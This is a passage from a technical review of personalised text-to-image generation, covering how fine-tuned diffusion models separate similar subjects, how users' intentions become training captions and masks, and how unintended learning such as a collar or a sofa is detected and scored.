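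In the caption "[v1] dog and [v2] dog", both concepts have the same class noun, and the map for "dog" covers both animals, so the noun can't link each token to its own dog. Breed names could help if the base model can locate each breed, but Zhang and colleagues report that pairs such as a Golden Retriever and a Border Collie remain notably difficult. The owner's dogs are the same breed, so breed names would not distinguish them.

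### When the user draws the masks

A mask marks each dog's pixels directly and needs no class noun. Break-a-Scene, a 2023 method, trains one token per masked object and makes each token's attention map match its object's mask. Su and colleagues found that it still confused similar objects. Two tokens could each learn the other's object, or both could learn a blend of the two.

They write the matching loss for object $i$ as the first expression below, and replace it after 200 steps with the second:

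$$L_{\text{match}} = \lVert \alpha M_i - A_i \rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{penalty}} = \lVert (1 - M_i) \odot A_i \rVert_2^2$$

$M_i$ is the mask, $A_i$ the attention map, and $\alpha$ the desired strength of attention inside the mask. The first loss already contains the whole of the second, because $M_i$ is zero outside the mask. Su and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the first loss rewards attention in the right place without discouraging it elsewhere. Switching from the first loss to the second removes the requirement for strong attention inside the mask.

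A small calculation shows why removing it could help. Suppose the two dogs are the same size and look so alike that a token gives both the same attention $a$. Apart from a constant factor, the matching loss is $(\alpha - a)^2 + a^2$, which is lowest at $a = \alpha/2$, so the token settles on half-strength attention to both dogs. The penalty alone is $a^2$, so it pushes the token away from whatever the dogs share, while the denoising loss preserves the information needed to draw its own dog. Starting with the penalty alone gave results that varied with the random seed, so the method needs the first 200 steps.

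In tests on 30 pictures, half of them with similar objects, likeness to the right object rose from 0.778 with Break-a-Scene to 0.792 with the new method. The score for leakage between objects, where lower is better, stayed at about 0.725. The paper's combined score multiplies likeness by leakage, so it rises when a method leaks more. Multiplying likeness by one minus leakage instead would rank a masked version of Textual Inversion slightly ahead of the new method. The main evidence for the penalty is therefore the example pictures, in which it separates similar objects more cleanly.

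Masks on the training picture also don't control the pictures generated later. When the objects looked alike, their features still leaked into each other during generation unless the user drew a box for each object. Generating a picture with the boxes took about eight minutes.

### Masks that the model estimates

Drawing masks takes effort, so Rahman, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Concept-driven Image Generation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, estimate them during training. Their method alternates between learning the tokens and redrawing the masks:

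1. Each token starts from a word such as "person" or from a short round of training without masks.
2. The program averages the token's attention maps over 50 noise levels and keeps the positions above a threshold. A further program, DenseCRF, adjusts the outline so that nearby pixels of similar colour fall on the same side.
3. Training updates the tokens with the denoising loss, counted only inside the masks, and with a second loss that matches each token's attention map to its mask.
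4. The updated tokens produce new attention maps, and so new masks. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually for about 400 steps.
5. With the masks fixed, training then adjusts the tokens and the generator together.

The estimated masks moved closer to hand-drawn ones during training. Rahman and colleagues compared the method with a version that kept its first automatic masks, using 120 concepts from the photo collection COCO. Updating the masks raised likeness measured by CLIP only from 0.899 to 0.906, but seventeen participants preferred the updated masks in 59 per cent of comparisons and the fixed ones in 22 per cent. With four concepts, the method learned each one but had trouble drawing them interacting.

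The procedure needs an accurate first map. If the first map for [v1] covers both terriers, the token learns from both, and its next map will probably cover both again. Similar concepts make this error likely. *MC²* (2024) notes that concepts with similar features can be hard to tell apart from their cross-attention maps. In an example from *SPDiffusion* (2024), a normal threshold on the map for "mouse" selected two subjects, while a high threshold selected only part of the right one, too little to serve as a mask. *SPDiffusion* therefore takes a few reliable points from the high-threshold map and uses self-attention to find the rest of the object.

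### Learning each subject from its own pictures

Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Decoupling for Multi-Subject Personalization of Text-to-Image Models*, start from separate photographs of each subject. For a Corgi and a Chow Chow, DreamBooth produced a Corgi with a Chow Chow's ears, even though it, like every method in the comparison, used detailed GPT-4V captions that described the surroundings.

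Their method, MuDI, cuts out the subjects and places them together at random sizes and positions on a white background, sometimes overlapping. The caption is "A photo of [v1] and [v2], simple background", where "simple background" describes the white. About 30 per cent of training examples are these composites. Kim, Park and Rhee had found that training on subjects masked against black led to poor backgrounds in generated images, but models trained with MuDI could still generate varied ones.

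MuDI also replaces a broad class noun with a more specific one, such as "Weimaraner" for "dog", and starts each new picture from noise that contains a faint arrangement of the cut-outs. To score the results, a program finds each subject in the generated picture and compares it with all the references:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \lVert S^{\text{ref}} - S^{\text{gen}} \rVert_F^2$$

$S^{\text{ref}}$ contains the similarities among the reference subjects, $S^{\text{gen}}$ contains the similarities between the generated subjects and the references, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared differences between the two. A blended dog resembles both references, which lowers the score.

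| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Without composites | 0.475 |
| Without the starting arrangement | 0.477 |
| Without specific class nouns | 0.556 |
| Full method | 0.637 |

These scores come from eight pairs of similar subjects on Stable Diffusion XL. Human raters judged the subjects unmixed twice as often with MuDI as with Cut-Mix, which joins whole photographs side by side. MuDI also separated two teddy bears on FLUX. It succeeded less often as the number of subjects grew, particularly when they were very similar.

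The specific nouns break the usual rule of leaving the target undescribed, but they may be necessary to keep two similar subjects distinct. The owner could write "[v1] white-eared terrier", as long as she repeats the phrase in later prompts.

Newer work stores each subject separately. *V-Engram* (He, Cai et al., 2026) freezes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and attaches a small set of learned vectors to each trigger. Each set affects the image only when its trigger is in the prompt. The paper trains vectors for seven dogs on 37 photographs and shows example images in which the dogs stay distinct. A prompt that includes two dogs' triggers still activates both sets of vectors, and the image features can still mix through attention.

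### Choosing a subject with a phrase

*UniVerse* skips both the mask and the training run for each user. The user attaches a picture and describes the part to take from it, for example "the man on the left". CLIP turns the picture into feature vectors $F_j$ and the phrase into a vector $x$. A trained layer then rescales and shifts the picture's features according to the phrase:

$$F'_j = g(x)\,F_j + h(x)$$

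The functions $g$ and $h$ learn to suppress features that the phrase does not refer to. The remaining information reaches the generator as extra image features and as a change to the modulation for the prompt word that names the subject. Modulation is the scaling and shifting that a diffusion transformer applies to its internal values.

The user supplies no mask, but the developers first trained the layer on masks from PhraseCut, a large collection of labelled images, to predict the outline of whatever a phrase described. Skipping this stage lowered the average score on their own multi-subject test from 48.64 to 47.89.

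That test, UniVerseBench, has 200 prompts and 20 reference pictures with two subjects each. *UniVerse* scored 51.5 out of 100 for likeness to the chosen subject, and the best competitor, MS-Diffusion, scored 50.4. The lead was much larger on XVerseBench, an existing test, where *UniVerse* scored 71.6 for likeness with several objects and the next best scored 62.6. But *UniVerse* scored lower than the older OmniGen, 66.7 against 74.3, for preserving people's identities in pictures with several subjects.

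*UniVerse* can keep up to six subjects distinct, but with seven to nine it may omit some or mix their identities. Features sometimes leak between subjects even with fewer, though a restrictive phrase such as "just the cat" helps. Vague phrases make the results worse. For the owner's photographs, "the terrier" would be too vague, while "the terrier with the white ear" at least refers to one dog.

### What a mask cannot settle

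A mask specifies which pixels a token should account for, but not which properties of those pixels belong to the target. For example, if a dog wears a collar in every training image, a mask that covers both doesn't specify whether the collar is part of the target.

Even perfect masks cannot show whether a shared feature is part of each concept. Suppose two game characters wear the same guard's uniform. The uniform lies inside both masks, whether it is part of each character or a costume that the user wants to put on other people. To distinguish these cases, the user needs counterexample images that show the characters in other clothes or the uniform on other people.

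Masks also give little information about small objects. DisenDiff's losses act on attention maps of 16 by 16 cells. A terrier that fills a quarter of the picture covers 64 of the 256 cells, but a brass tag that fills 0.2 per cent covers about half a cell. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only objects that filled at least 15 per cent of the picture.

Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with everyday photographs in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*. To train image classifiers, they wanted pictures of objects without the things that usually appear with them, such as skis without a skier. Their method, DecoupleGen, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on one photograph at a time, with a mask and a token each for the object, the thing it usually appears with and the background. When the object was a remote control, the mask was so thin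 that the token learned nothing recognisable, and the prompt "A photo of [Vremote]" produced no remote control.

Crowded scenes caused a different failure. One photograph showed a person with a handbag, along with a table and a cake. Removing the person could also remove the table and the cake, because a single background token had to represent everything outside the two masks and did not keep all of it.

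Removing one companion object could also strengthen the link with another. Pictures of wine glasses without people often kept the dining table, and pictures of cups gained spoons that were in neither the original photograph nor the prompt. Using 18,000 generated pictures still raised the classifiers' average precision for objects without their usual companions from 24.1 to 27.2 per cent. In a separate examination of 14 classes, using 96,000 pictures, remote controls gained the least and computer mice the most. Both are small, so size alone does not predict which objects gain little.

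### Two terriers in every photograph

The owner's four photographs all show both terriers on the green sofa. If each mark attaches to one of the two trigger tokens, four assignments are possible. The correct one assigns the ear to [v1] and the paw to [v2]. The others swap the marks, assign both to [v1], or assign both to [v2].

| What the owner adds | Assignments that fit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
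| "[v1] dog and [v2] dog on a green sofa" | 4 | which mark belongs to which dog |
| "[v1] dog on the left and [v2] dog on the right, on a green sofa" | 1, if the base model follows the positions | features that both dogs share in every picture |
| A mask for each dog | 1 | collar, pose and light inside each outline |
| A photograph of the first dog alone, captioned "[v1] dog" | 1 | how the sister looks on her own |

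The first caption keeps the sofa out of the triggers but doesn't separate the dogs. Adding the dogs' positions helps if they change places between photographs and the captions are updated to match. If the first dog is always on the left, [v1] may also store that dog's position on the sofa.

The masks establish which dog is which during training, even if the base model confuses left and right, but they aren't used when she asks for a new picture. A prompt for both dogs could therefore still give the sister a white ear.

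A photograph of the first dog alone shows that [v1] has a white ear and no white paw, so the paw in the other four photographs has to come from [v2]. In practice, this makes the correct assignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so she should photograph the sister alone as well. If she takes these pictures away from the sofa and without the collar, they also serve as counterexample images for both. The joint photographs remain useful because only they show the dogs' relative size.

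If she cannot take new photographs, she can use the masks to cut out the dogs and make composites, as MuDI does. This works poorly if the dogs always lie pressed together, because each cut-out will lack the part that the other dog covers.

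## Turning a user's intention into training data

Captions, masks and extra photographs can separate a terrier from the sofa it sits on or from another dog, but the owner has to know which of them to use. Many people start with a wish such as "my dog, in other places" and don't know what it implies for a caption. In *IntentTuner*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2024) first watched people translate such wishes into training data by hand, then built a program that does it for the user.

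### Four practitioners at work

The researchers observed and interviewed four people who regularly fine-tune image generators. One was a hobbyist who shared his models online, two trained models for academic research, and the fourth, who had a background in illustration, trained them for commercial use. Each fine-tuned one model in a familiar field, using their own pictures, and another in an unfamiliar field.

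The hobbyist had only seven pictures for one of his characters. He wanted the training to emphasise the clothes, so he duplicated the pictures and cropped the copies to the clothing. He also cropped out watermarks, but had no easy way to remove a blurred background. All four found preparing the data tedious. Automatic captions did not solve the problem, because captioning software describes a picture without any information about what the user wants from it. For the same reason, the hobbyist doubted that software could take over the job.

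From these sessions, Zeng and colleagues derived a scheme with three parts. The domain is the kind of picture, such as a game character, a portrait or a painting. A concept is something in the pictures. It can be an attribute such as hair colour, an instance such as a face or a costume, or what they call imagery, such as the lighting or a blurred background. The operation says what should happen to the concept in new pictures:

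- Keep: the concept appears whenever the prompt contains the trigger token.
- Modify: the user can change the concept through the prompt.
- Delete: the concept does not appear.

Some combinations make no sense. A user can delete a hat but not a hair colour, since hair always has one. Keeping a costume means keeping all its attributes, and modifying it means replacing it with another.

The scheme separates two kinds of unwanted feature. The terrier's owner should choose "modify" for the green sofa, because she may want it in an occasional picture, and "delete" for a watermark, because nobody would ask for one.

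### Keep the costume, change the weapon, delete the watermark

A user of IntentTuner describes the goal in ordinary language and can draw numbered boxes on the reference images to show what the words refer to. The boxes help when the words aren't specific enough. In one of the paper's examples, a man owns a black leather jacket and a black striped one, so "black jacket" could mean either. A language model turns the input into a list of concepts and operations, which the user can check and edit.

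One of the paper's examples is a game character whose costume should stay, whose weapon should be changeable and whose watermark should go. An object detector looks for all three in every picture. If the user has boxed an example, the program discards finds that do not resemble it. It then treats each concept according to its operation:

| Choice | What happens to the images | What happens to the captions |
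|---|---|---|
| Keep the costume | the program adds a crop of the costume as an extra training image | it removes any words that describe the costume |
| Modify the weapon | it adds a crop only if the weapon fills less than a set share of the picture, 40 per cent by default | it adds a detailed description of the weapon |
| Delete the watermark | it paints over the watermark to match the surrounding area | no change |

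For example, the captioner might write "[v], a woman in a blue coat with gold buttons, holding a sword in front of a castle". The corrected caption would be "[v], a woman holding a long silver sword with a curved guard, in front of a castle". The correction follows the captioning rule from the experiments on selectively informative descriptions, but the user's stated operations determine what the caption names.

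Editing the images changes what they show, which captions cannot do. A crop of the coat shows the costume without the sword, so it can serve as a counterexample image. Painting out the watermark removes it from the evidence if the repair is clean, but a smudge in the same corner of every picture would be a new shared feature.

The crops of the weapon are riskier. IntentTuner puts the trigger token, [v], at the start of its captions. If it does this for a crop that shows only the sword, that training example links [v] to what the user wants to change. The model should associate the sword mostly with the words of the detailed description instead, but leaving the trigger out of the caption would be safer.

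The user also doesn't specify what to do with the character's face. The caption describes her as "a woman", so her distinctive facial features can become associated with [v] along with the coat. That suits a user who wants more pictures of this character, but not one who wants to put the coat on other people. IntentTuner carries out the operations the user states, but everything else depends on which details the captioner includes.

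### Measuring the stated intention

Training tools usually plot the loss, which shows whether training is converging but not whether the costume is right. Zeng and colleagues therefore added two measures that follow the user's list. Stability applies to concepts the user wants to keep. It compares $M$ generated images $I_i$ with $N$ crops $R_j$ of the concept:

$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(I_i, R_j)$$

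The similarity comes from a network trained on people's preferences among images. Controllability applies to concepts the user wants to modify. The program generates images from prompts with opposite attributes, such as short and long hair, and checks which of the two descriptions each image matches better:

$$\mathrm{Controllability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s'_i}}$$

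Here $s_i$ is the image's similarity to the attribute in its prompt and $s'_i$ is its similarity to the opposite attribute. A model that ignores the prompt scores about 0.5, but the formula as printed has a narrow range. An image with a similarity of 0.30 to the prompt's attribute and 0.20 to the opposite one scores only 0.525. The measure can still rank stages of the same training run, but it is not a percentage of successes.

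Twelve postgraduate students, half of them experts and half new to fine-tuning, used IntentTuner and a common pair of tools, Kohya-ss for training and Stable Diffusion Web UI for generation. Their task was to train a model of a woman called Sophia. Her face had to stay the same, her hairstyle had to be adjustable, she should never wear a hat, and she had two outfits to switch between. Participants then rated both systems on a scale from 1 to 7:

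| | IntentTuner | Kohya-ss and Web UI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 6.00 | 3.42 |
| Useful | 6.50 | 4.17 |
| Flexible | 6.17 | 3.42 |
| Engaging | 6.67 | 3.25 |

These are large differences for a small study, but they concern the experience of using the software. The evidence that the resulting models were better consists of example images and the participants' unanimous opinion. IntentTuner also combined training and generation in one interface, which alone could make it easier to use. The researchers wrote Sophia's requirements themselves, so the study tested how well the program carries out a clear intention but not whether it can work out an unclear one.

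Current products contain a simpler version of the scheme. Adobe's *Create and train custom models*, a help page updated in October 2026, asks users to choose between a style and a subject and to upload 10 to 30 images that differ in the features that should vary in later outputs. The software then suggests captions and tags, and at least three tags should describe permanent characteristics. An earlier page, Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, tells users not to tag changeable attributes, such as an object that a character is holding. Separating permanent from changeable attributes is close to the distinction between "keep" and "modify", but the user still has to notice each feature that needs a decision.

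### Training an assistant to ask

A program could point out the undecided features by asking about them. The difficulty is choosing the questions, since a photograph contains far more details than anyone would answer questions about. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much its answer should improve the result:

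$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\mid h, a, o\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\mid h\big]$$

The conversation so far is $h$, the question is $a$, a possible answer is $o$, and $U(y)$ is how useful the result $y$ is to the user. The first term is the highest usefulness the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, and the second is the highest it can expect without asking.

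Their work concerns requests for single images, not fine-tuning data. To train an assistant, they made requests with known gaps from long human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details, each with a yes-or-no check. A program then hid between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones, and rewrote the rest as a short request. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole. Its eight hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and a tree.

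The assistant saw only the request. A second language model played the user. It had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote a new description $y$, and a third model checked it for the hidden details $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\chi_i(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hidden details, and the check $\chi_i$ is 1 if the description contains detail $i$ and 0 otherwise. An assistant that recovered the horse and buggy, the sky, and the tree would score 3 out of 8, or 37.5 per cent.

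The assistant was Qwen3-8B, an open language model. For each request, it held 32 conversations, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever it had done in the conversations that scored above the group's average. In one version, the simulated user answered every question. In another, it could lose patience and stop. The table gives the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests, with a patient user:

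| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Training hardly changed the scores when the assistants asked no questions, so nearly all of the gain comes from asking better questions and using the answers. The trained assistants were less good at deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose the number of questions, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, largely because they asked too few.

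M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered up to 15 questions before the program generated the image. Participants answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished a round in 440 seconds instead of 534. Answering the questions raised the generated image's similarity to the photograph by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. Conversations with the trained assistant contained more words because it asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones about what the picture should include.

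### From missing details to the roles of visible ones

For fine-tuning, the assistant would need to ask different questions. In the experiment, it had to find out what was in a picture it could not see. The terrier's owner has already supplied the pictures, but they do not show the role of each thing in them. Asking her "Should the green sofa appear in new pictures?" would therefore be more useful than asking "What should the background include?" Her answer would also distinguish her from her brother, who wants the sofa in his greeting cards.

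The value formula becomes simple if each feature either belongs to the trigger token or does not. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the feature included, and $L$ the harm done by a wrong guess in either direction. Without asking, the assistant picks the likelier role and is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, so the answer is worth

$$V = L\,\min(p,\, 1-p)$$

Few owners want the model to learn a sofa as part of their dog. With $p = 0.05$ and $L = 10$, asking about the sofa is worth 0.5. Owners differ more about a collar, so with $p = 0.4$ and $L = 4$, asking about it is worth 1.6. An assistant that can ask only one question should ask about the collar and treat the sofa as unwanted, even though a wrong guess about the sofa would do more harm.

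Carrying the training method over would require the assistant to be a model that accepts images. Each training example would have to be a set of photographs in which each shared feature has a hidden role, such as "keep" or "modify". The same photographs should appear in different examples with different roles, so that the assistant cannot learn one fixed answer. The assistant would output captions, crops or a request for another photograph.

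Scoring would take the most compute, because the final test of a training set is the model it produces. If each of the roughly 72,000 conversations in the main training run ended in a five-minute DreamBooth run, fine-tuning alone would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. It would take less compute to reward the assistant for recovering the right roles and fine-tune generators only for a sample. M R and colleagues took a similar shortcut by scoring the written description and checking the images separately.

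### When the owner of a style means something else

Questions help only if the program interprets the answers as the user meant them. The interpretation of a word like "style" can be very different from what the user meant. Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for four professional illustrators in New York. Each model was a LoRA trained for 3,000 steps on 30 of the illustrator's pictures, with automatic captions. The illustrators spent two to three hours generating images and discussing them.

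They agreed that the models had copied parts of their work well, particularly textures, colours and shading, but none thought these parts added up to their style. One liked a texture in her results but could not tell whether it was grass or rock, because the model had mixed the different textures she uses for each.

The illustrators also counted their subjects as part of their style. When the same illustrator's class had to draw self-portraits, she drew herself holding herself in her hands, because she did not know how to convey her style in a face alone. Another, who had never drawn animals for her portfolio, did not recognise her style in the model's picture of a zoo. The results came closer to the illustrators' styles when they prompted for things they would actually draw, such as one man's Humpty Dumpty with a bow tie and a blank smile.

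These illustrators would have trouble with the request "keep the style, modify the subject" in the keep-modify-delete scheme. If an illustrator regards the choice of subject as part of the style, the usual style captions remove something that should stay, because they describe the subject. A program could ask, "Should the model also learn what you tend to draw?" It would be harder to ask about the link between a texture and the thing it depicts, because that link is neither a separate object nor an attribute of the whole picture.

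The illustrators judged one another's models more generously than their own. One found that her model's images lacked the varying line thickness she enjoys drawing, but a colleague who did not know her work well was struck by how accurately the same images copied her brushwork. A client might therefore accept a copy that the artist rejects, and a program that learns a style from the client's answers could aim for a different result than one that learns from the artist's.

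Porquet and colleagues approached seven illustrators and three declined, leaving four volunteers, who cannot represent the profession. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also old, and a newer model might well reproduce the lines. The automatic captions may have added to the problem. In *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI* (2024), another study of artists' own work, the researchers chose the wording of the captions with each artist to get the terms of their field right. But improving the lines and the terms would not settle whether a subject belongs to a style.

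### Wishes that form during the work

A more basic objection to asking first is that users may not know what they want until they see a wrong result. The terrier's owner had never thought about the sofa before it turned up in a picture of her dog asleep in the sun. After seeing their models' output, some of the illustrators went back to their websites, where the training images came from, and removed pictures they now felt were out of date.

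*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) documents the same problem with text. Its participants needed criteria to grade the outputs of language models, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Bad outputs led them to add or change criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. The study by M R and colleagues could not show this effect because its participants could see the target photograph throughout, but they still left out visible details.

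*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows users pictures early and builds the prompt from their choices. For example, a user who wants an app icon for hiking chooses among pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. In a study with 128 people working on their own tasks, participants rated the results as 19.8 per cent closer to their intention than those of ordinary prompting. Interviews and comments suggested that the process also helped them discover preferences they could not at first put into words.

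*ProactGen* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions on a draft video, made from the user's prompt with 8 denoising steps instead of 20. A vision-language model then generates up to five questions about the draft. One round of questions raised the similarity to the intended video from 0.658 to 0.678, while four rounds of a method that rewrites the prompt automatically reached 0.669. However, the users were simulated and each had a fixed reference video, so the experiment shows that drafts help to find missing details, but not that they help people who change their minds.

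The same approach could work for fine-tuning. A program could train briefly on the four photographs, generate the terrier on a beach and, if the sofa still appears, ask the owner whether to keep it. The draft need not be good. In CrasH's comparison of captions, the style was already visible at step 500 of 4,000. If the owner says no, the program can add the sofa to the captions and restart training.

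Restarting fine-tuning takes longer than changing a prompt. According to Adobe, users cannot retrain a finished custom model, but they can duplicate its images into a new one and train that, which takes from half an hour to a few hours and uses credits each time. IntentTuner reduces this waste by showing sample images during training, so a user can notice a fault before the run ends.

Correction also has limits that faster training would not remove. One illustrator said an unfamiliar commission forces her to find something new, and her work changes as a result. She said the model "can only reproduce what has already been done". She can add the new pictures to the training set only after she has drawn them.

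The terrier's owner faces a more practical limit, because a draft exposes only the faults its prompts happen to test. She will easily notice a sofa on a beach, but the red collar looks right in every picture because her dog usually wears it. She may not find out that the collar has become part of [v] until she asks for a picture of the dog in the bath.

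## How unintended learning is detected and which failures persist

If the model has learned the dog's collar as part of [v], reproducing the collar can raise its image-similarity scores, because the dog wears it in all the owner's photographs. Masking the background, as Kim, Park and Rhee did for their subject-alignment score, prevents the model from raising its score by copying the sofa, but it can still do so by copying the collar.

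### Scores that reward copying

*Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* tracks the scores of a DreamBooth model during training. The DINO score against the training photographs hardly changed, even after the model had fully overfitted. The score against unseen photographs of the same subject moved more closely with the CLIP text score, so it gave some warning that the model was failing to follow prompts.

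The researchers built a dataset with a separate test set. It has 20 subjects, half living things and half rigid objects, with five training and ten test photographs each. Every test photograph has ten captions that describe the scene but not the subject. One caption has the subject wearing a Santa hat beside a small white Christmas tree. The model generates five pictures for each caption, 10,000 in all, and the program compares each picture with the test photograph its caption describes.

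Copying the training background now lowers the score, because a sofa does not resemble a Christmas tree. But copying a collar that the dog wears in all 15 photographs still raises it. The test also needs photographs taken in varied places, which the terrier's owner does not have, and it does not cover styles or several subjects at once.

A score can also be suspiciously high. *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested IP-Adapter-Plus, an encoder method that takes one reference image. On the original DreamBooth subjects it scored 0.846 on DINO, whereas real photographs of the same subject had scored 0.774 against one another. If a generated picture is closer to the reference than another real photograph is, it has probably copied the pose, framing or background, producing the copy-and-paste artefacts described earlier.

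### Vision-language models as judges

Peng and colleagues wanted an automatic score closer to human judgement. They collected 150 reference images and 1,350 prompts, and had GPT-4o rate each generated picture from 0 to 4, once for preserving the subject or style and once for following the prompt. They chose ratings over side-by-side comparisons because the order of the images influences GPT-4o's choice. Seven trained people rated the same pictures. The table shows how strongly different ratings of subject preservation correlated, for four of the seven methods tested:

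| Method | Two people | GPT-4o and people | DINO and people | CLIP-I and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.647 | 0.611 | 0.547 | 0.531 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.474 | 0.513 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.614 | 0.386 | 0.158 | 0.274 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.603 | 0.407 | −0.043 | 0.132 |

For IP-Adapter-Plus, the DINO score had essentially no relation to people's judgments, perhaps partly because nearly all the model's images closely resemble the reference, which leaves little variation to rank. GPT-4o agreed with people much more, but still less than they agreed with one another.

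Human raters can also give a copy a high score for preservation. Of the seven methods, they scored IP-Adapter-Plus highest for preserving the subject, at 0.755 out of 1, and lowest for following the prompt, at 0.541. Peng and colleagues rank methods by the product of GPT-4o's scores for preservation and prompt following, which puts DreamBooth with LoRA first. Copying lowers this product only when the prompt conflicts with what the model copied.

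The judge's instructions also need testing. Telling GPT-4o to ignore the background slightly lowered its agreement with people for six of the seven methods. Asking it to reason step by step lowered agreement on subject preservation for all seven, possibly because the reasoning drew attention to irrelevant background and texture.

Later benchmarks made judging cheaper and more detailed. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSH-Bench*, estimate that scoring one model on their 459 subjects with the DreamBench++ method takes about 20,000 calls to GPT-4o and costs more than $400. They instead trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 examples that five people had scored and explained. Its correlation with human ratings of subject preservation was 9.4 per cent higher than that of DreamBench++. They also sorted the prompts into six kinds, such as a new background or a changed attribute.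 None of the 19 methods they tested did well across all categories of subject. *RefVNLI* (2025) describes another trained judge, which checks whether an image matches both the subject and the prompt.

Small faults remain hard to detect automatically. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language judge agreed with people about whether a picture fitted its prompt (rank correlation 0.70) about as well as people agreed with one another. But it scored images with unreadable text or glitches at the edges of objects too highly, so an owner who cares about the engraving on a brass tag should check it herself.

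Newer judges will probably detect more details, but better detection doesn't establish which features the owner wanted. If a collar appears in both the references and the result, a high score for preservation is reasonable. A judge can be more useful when the owner asks a narrower question, such as "Is the dog wearing a red collar?"

### Changing one feature at a time

The owner can turn such questions into a test of her own model. She lists the features that her photographs share and writes a plain prompt, "a photo of [v] dog". For each feature, she writes a second prompt that differs only by asking for something incompatible with that feature. If the dog is lying down in every photograph, "standing" is better than "not lying down", which still contains the words for the unwanted pose. A prompt for the dog swimming would change the place, the pose and perhaps the collar together, so a failure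 would be hard to trace to one feature.

She also runs every prompt on the base model with the same random seeds, replacing "[v] dog" with "brown terrier". This shows how often the feature would have appeared without fine-tuning, and whether the base model can follow the changed prompt at all.

The counts below are invented. They show how many of 20 pictures contain each feature before and after the change to the prompt:

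| Feature | Words added | Base model, before | Base model, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green sofa | "on a beach" | 1 | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| Red collar | "with a bare neck" | 4 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Lying down | "standing" | 6 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Open mouth | "with its mouth closed" | 9 | 8 | 14 | 13 |

In this example, the dog lies down more often than an ordinary terrier, but it stands when the prompt specifies that, so the owner can tolerate the bias. The collar is a more serious problem because the base model usually draws a bare neck on request and the fine-tuned model almost never does. Prompting removes the sofa from most pictures but not all. The result for the mouth is unclear because the base model doesn't follow the added words either, so the owner should try another wording before attributing the failure to [v].

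She should also count the images in every set that show the white ear, because a model that could no longer reproduce the dog would easily pass the rest of the test.

Twenty pictures are enough to find a common fault but not to rule out a rare one. If the sofa's true rate were 14 per cent, a set of 20 pictures would still contain no sofa about one time in 20, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A set of 60 would miss the sofa that often if its true rate were about 5 per cent. The whole test in the table takes 200 pictures, because all four features share the same plain prompt.

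### Searching for changes nobody listed

A prompt test covers only the features that the owner thought of. Another approach compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and searches for differences automatically. Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, search for ordinary words whose pictures have changed as a side effect of training. Their program starts from a template such as "A photo of a", followed by a blank, and looks for the word that makes the two models' cross-attention maps differ most. For a prompt $p$, the difference is

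$$D(p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert A_b^{(\ell)}(p, z_s) - A_m^{(\ell)}(p, z_s)\right\rVert_1$$

Here $A_b^{(\ell)}$ and $A_m^{(\ell)}$ are the attention maps of the base and modified models in layer $\ell$, $z_s$ is one of $S$ samples of starting noise, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. The program repeats the search 500 times and reports the words that come up most often.

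After DreamBooth training on photographs of a dog, the list for Stable Diffusion 3.5 included "bible", "dragon" and "devil", while the list for Stable Diffusion 2.1 included "dog" itself, "woman" and "car". To check the lists, Laria and colleagues generated 100 pictures per word with each model and compared the matching pairs. On version 2.1, the average CLIP similarity was 0.81 for listed words and 0.84 for words the program had rated as stable. On version 3.5, it was 0.81 for both groups, and the other measures of difference were also nearly equal. The pictures therefore give little support to the claim that "bible" and "devil" changed more than other words.

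There is somewhat better evidence that fine-tuning has uneven side effects. Laria and colleagues used each model to generate 240 images of every class in a set, such as 102 kinds of flower, and then used those images to classify real photographs. Accuracy on a flower should fall if the model's representation of it has deteriorated. Across DreamBooth models trained on ten different concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on flowers fell by only 2.88 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 12.21.

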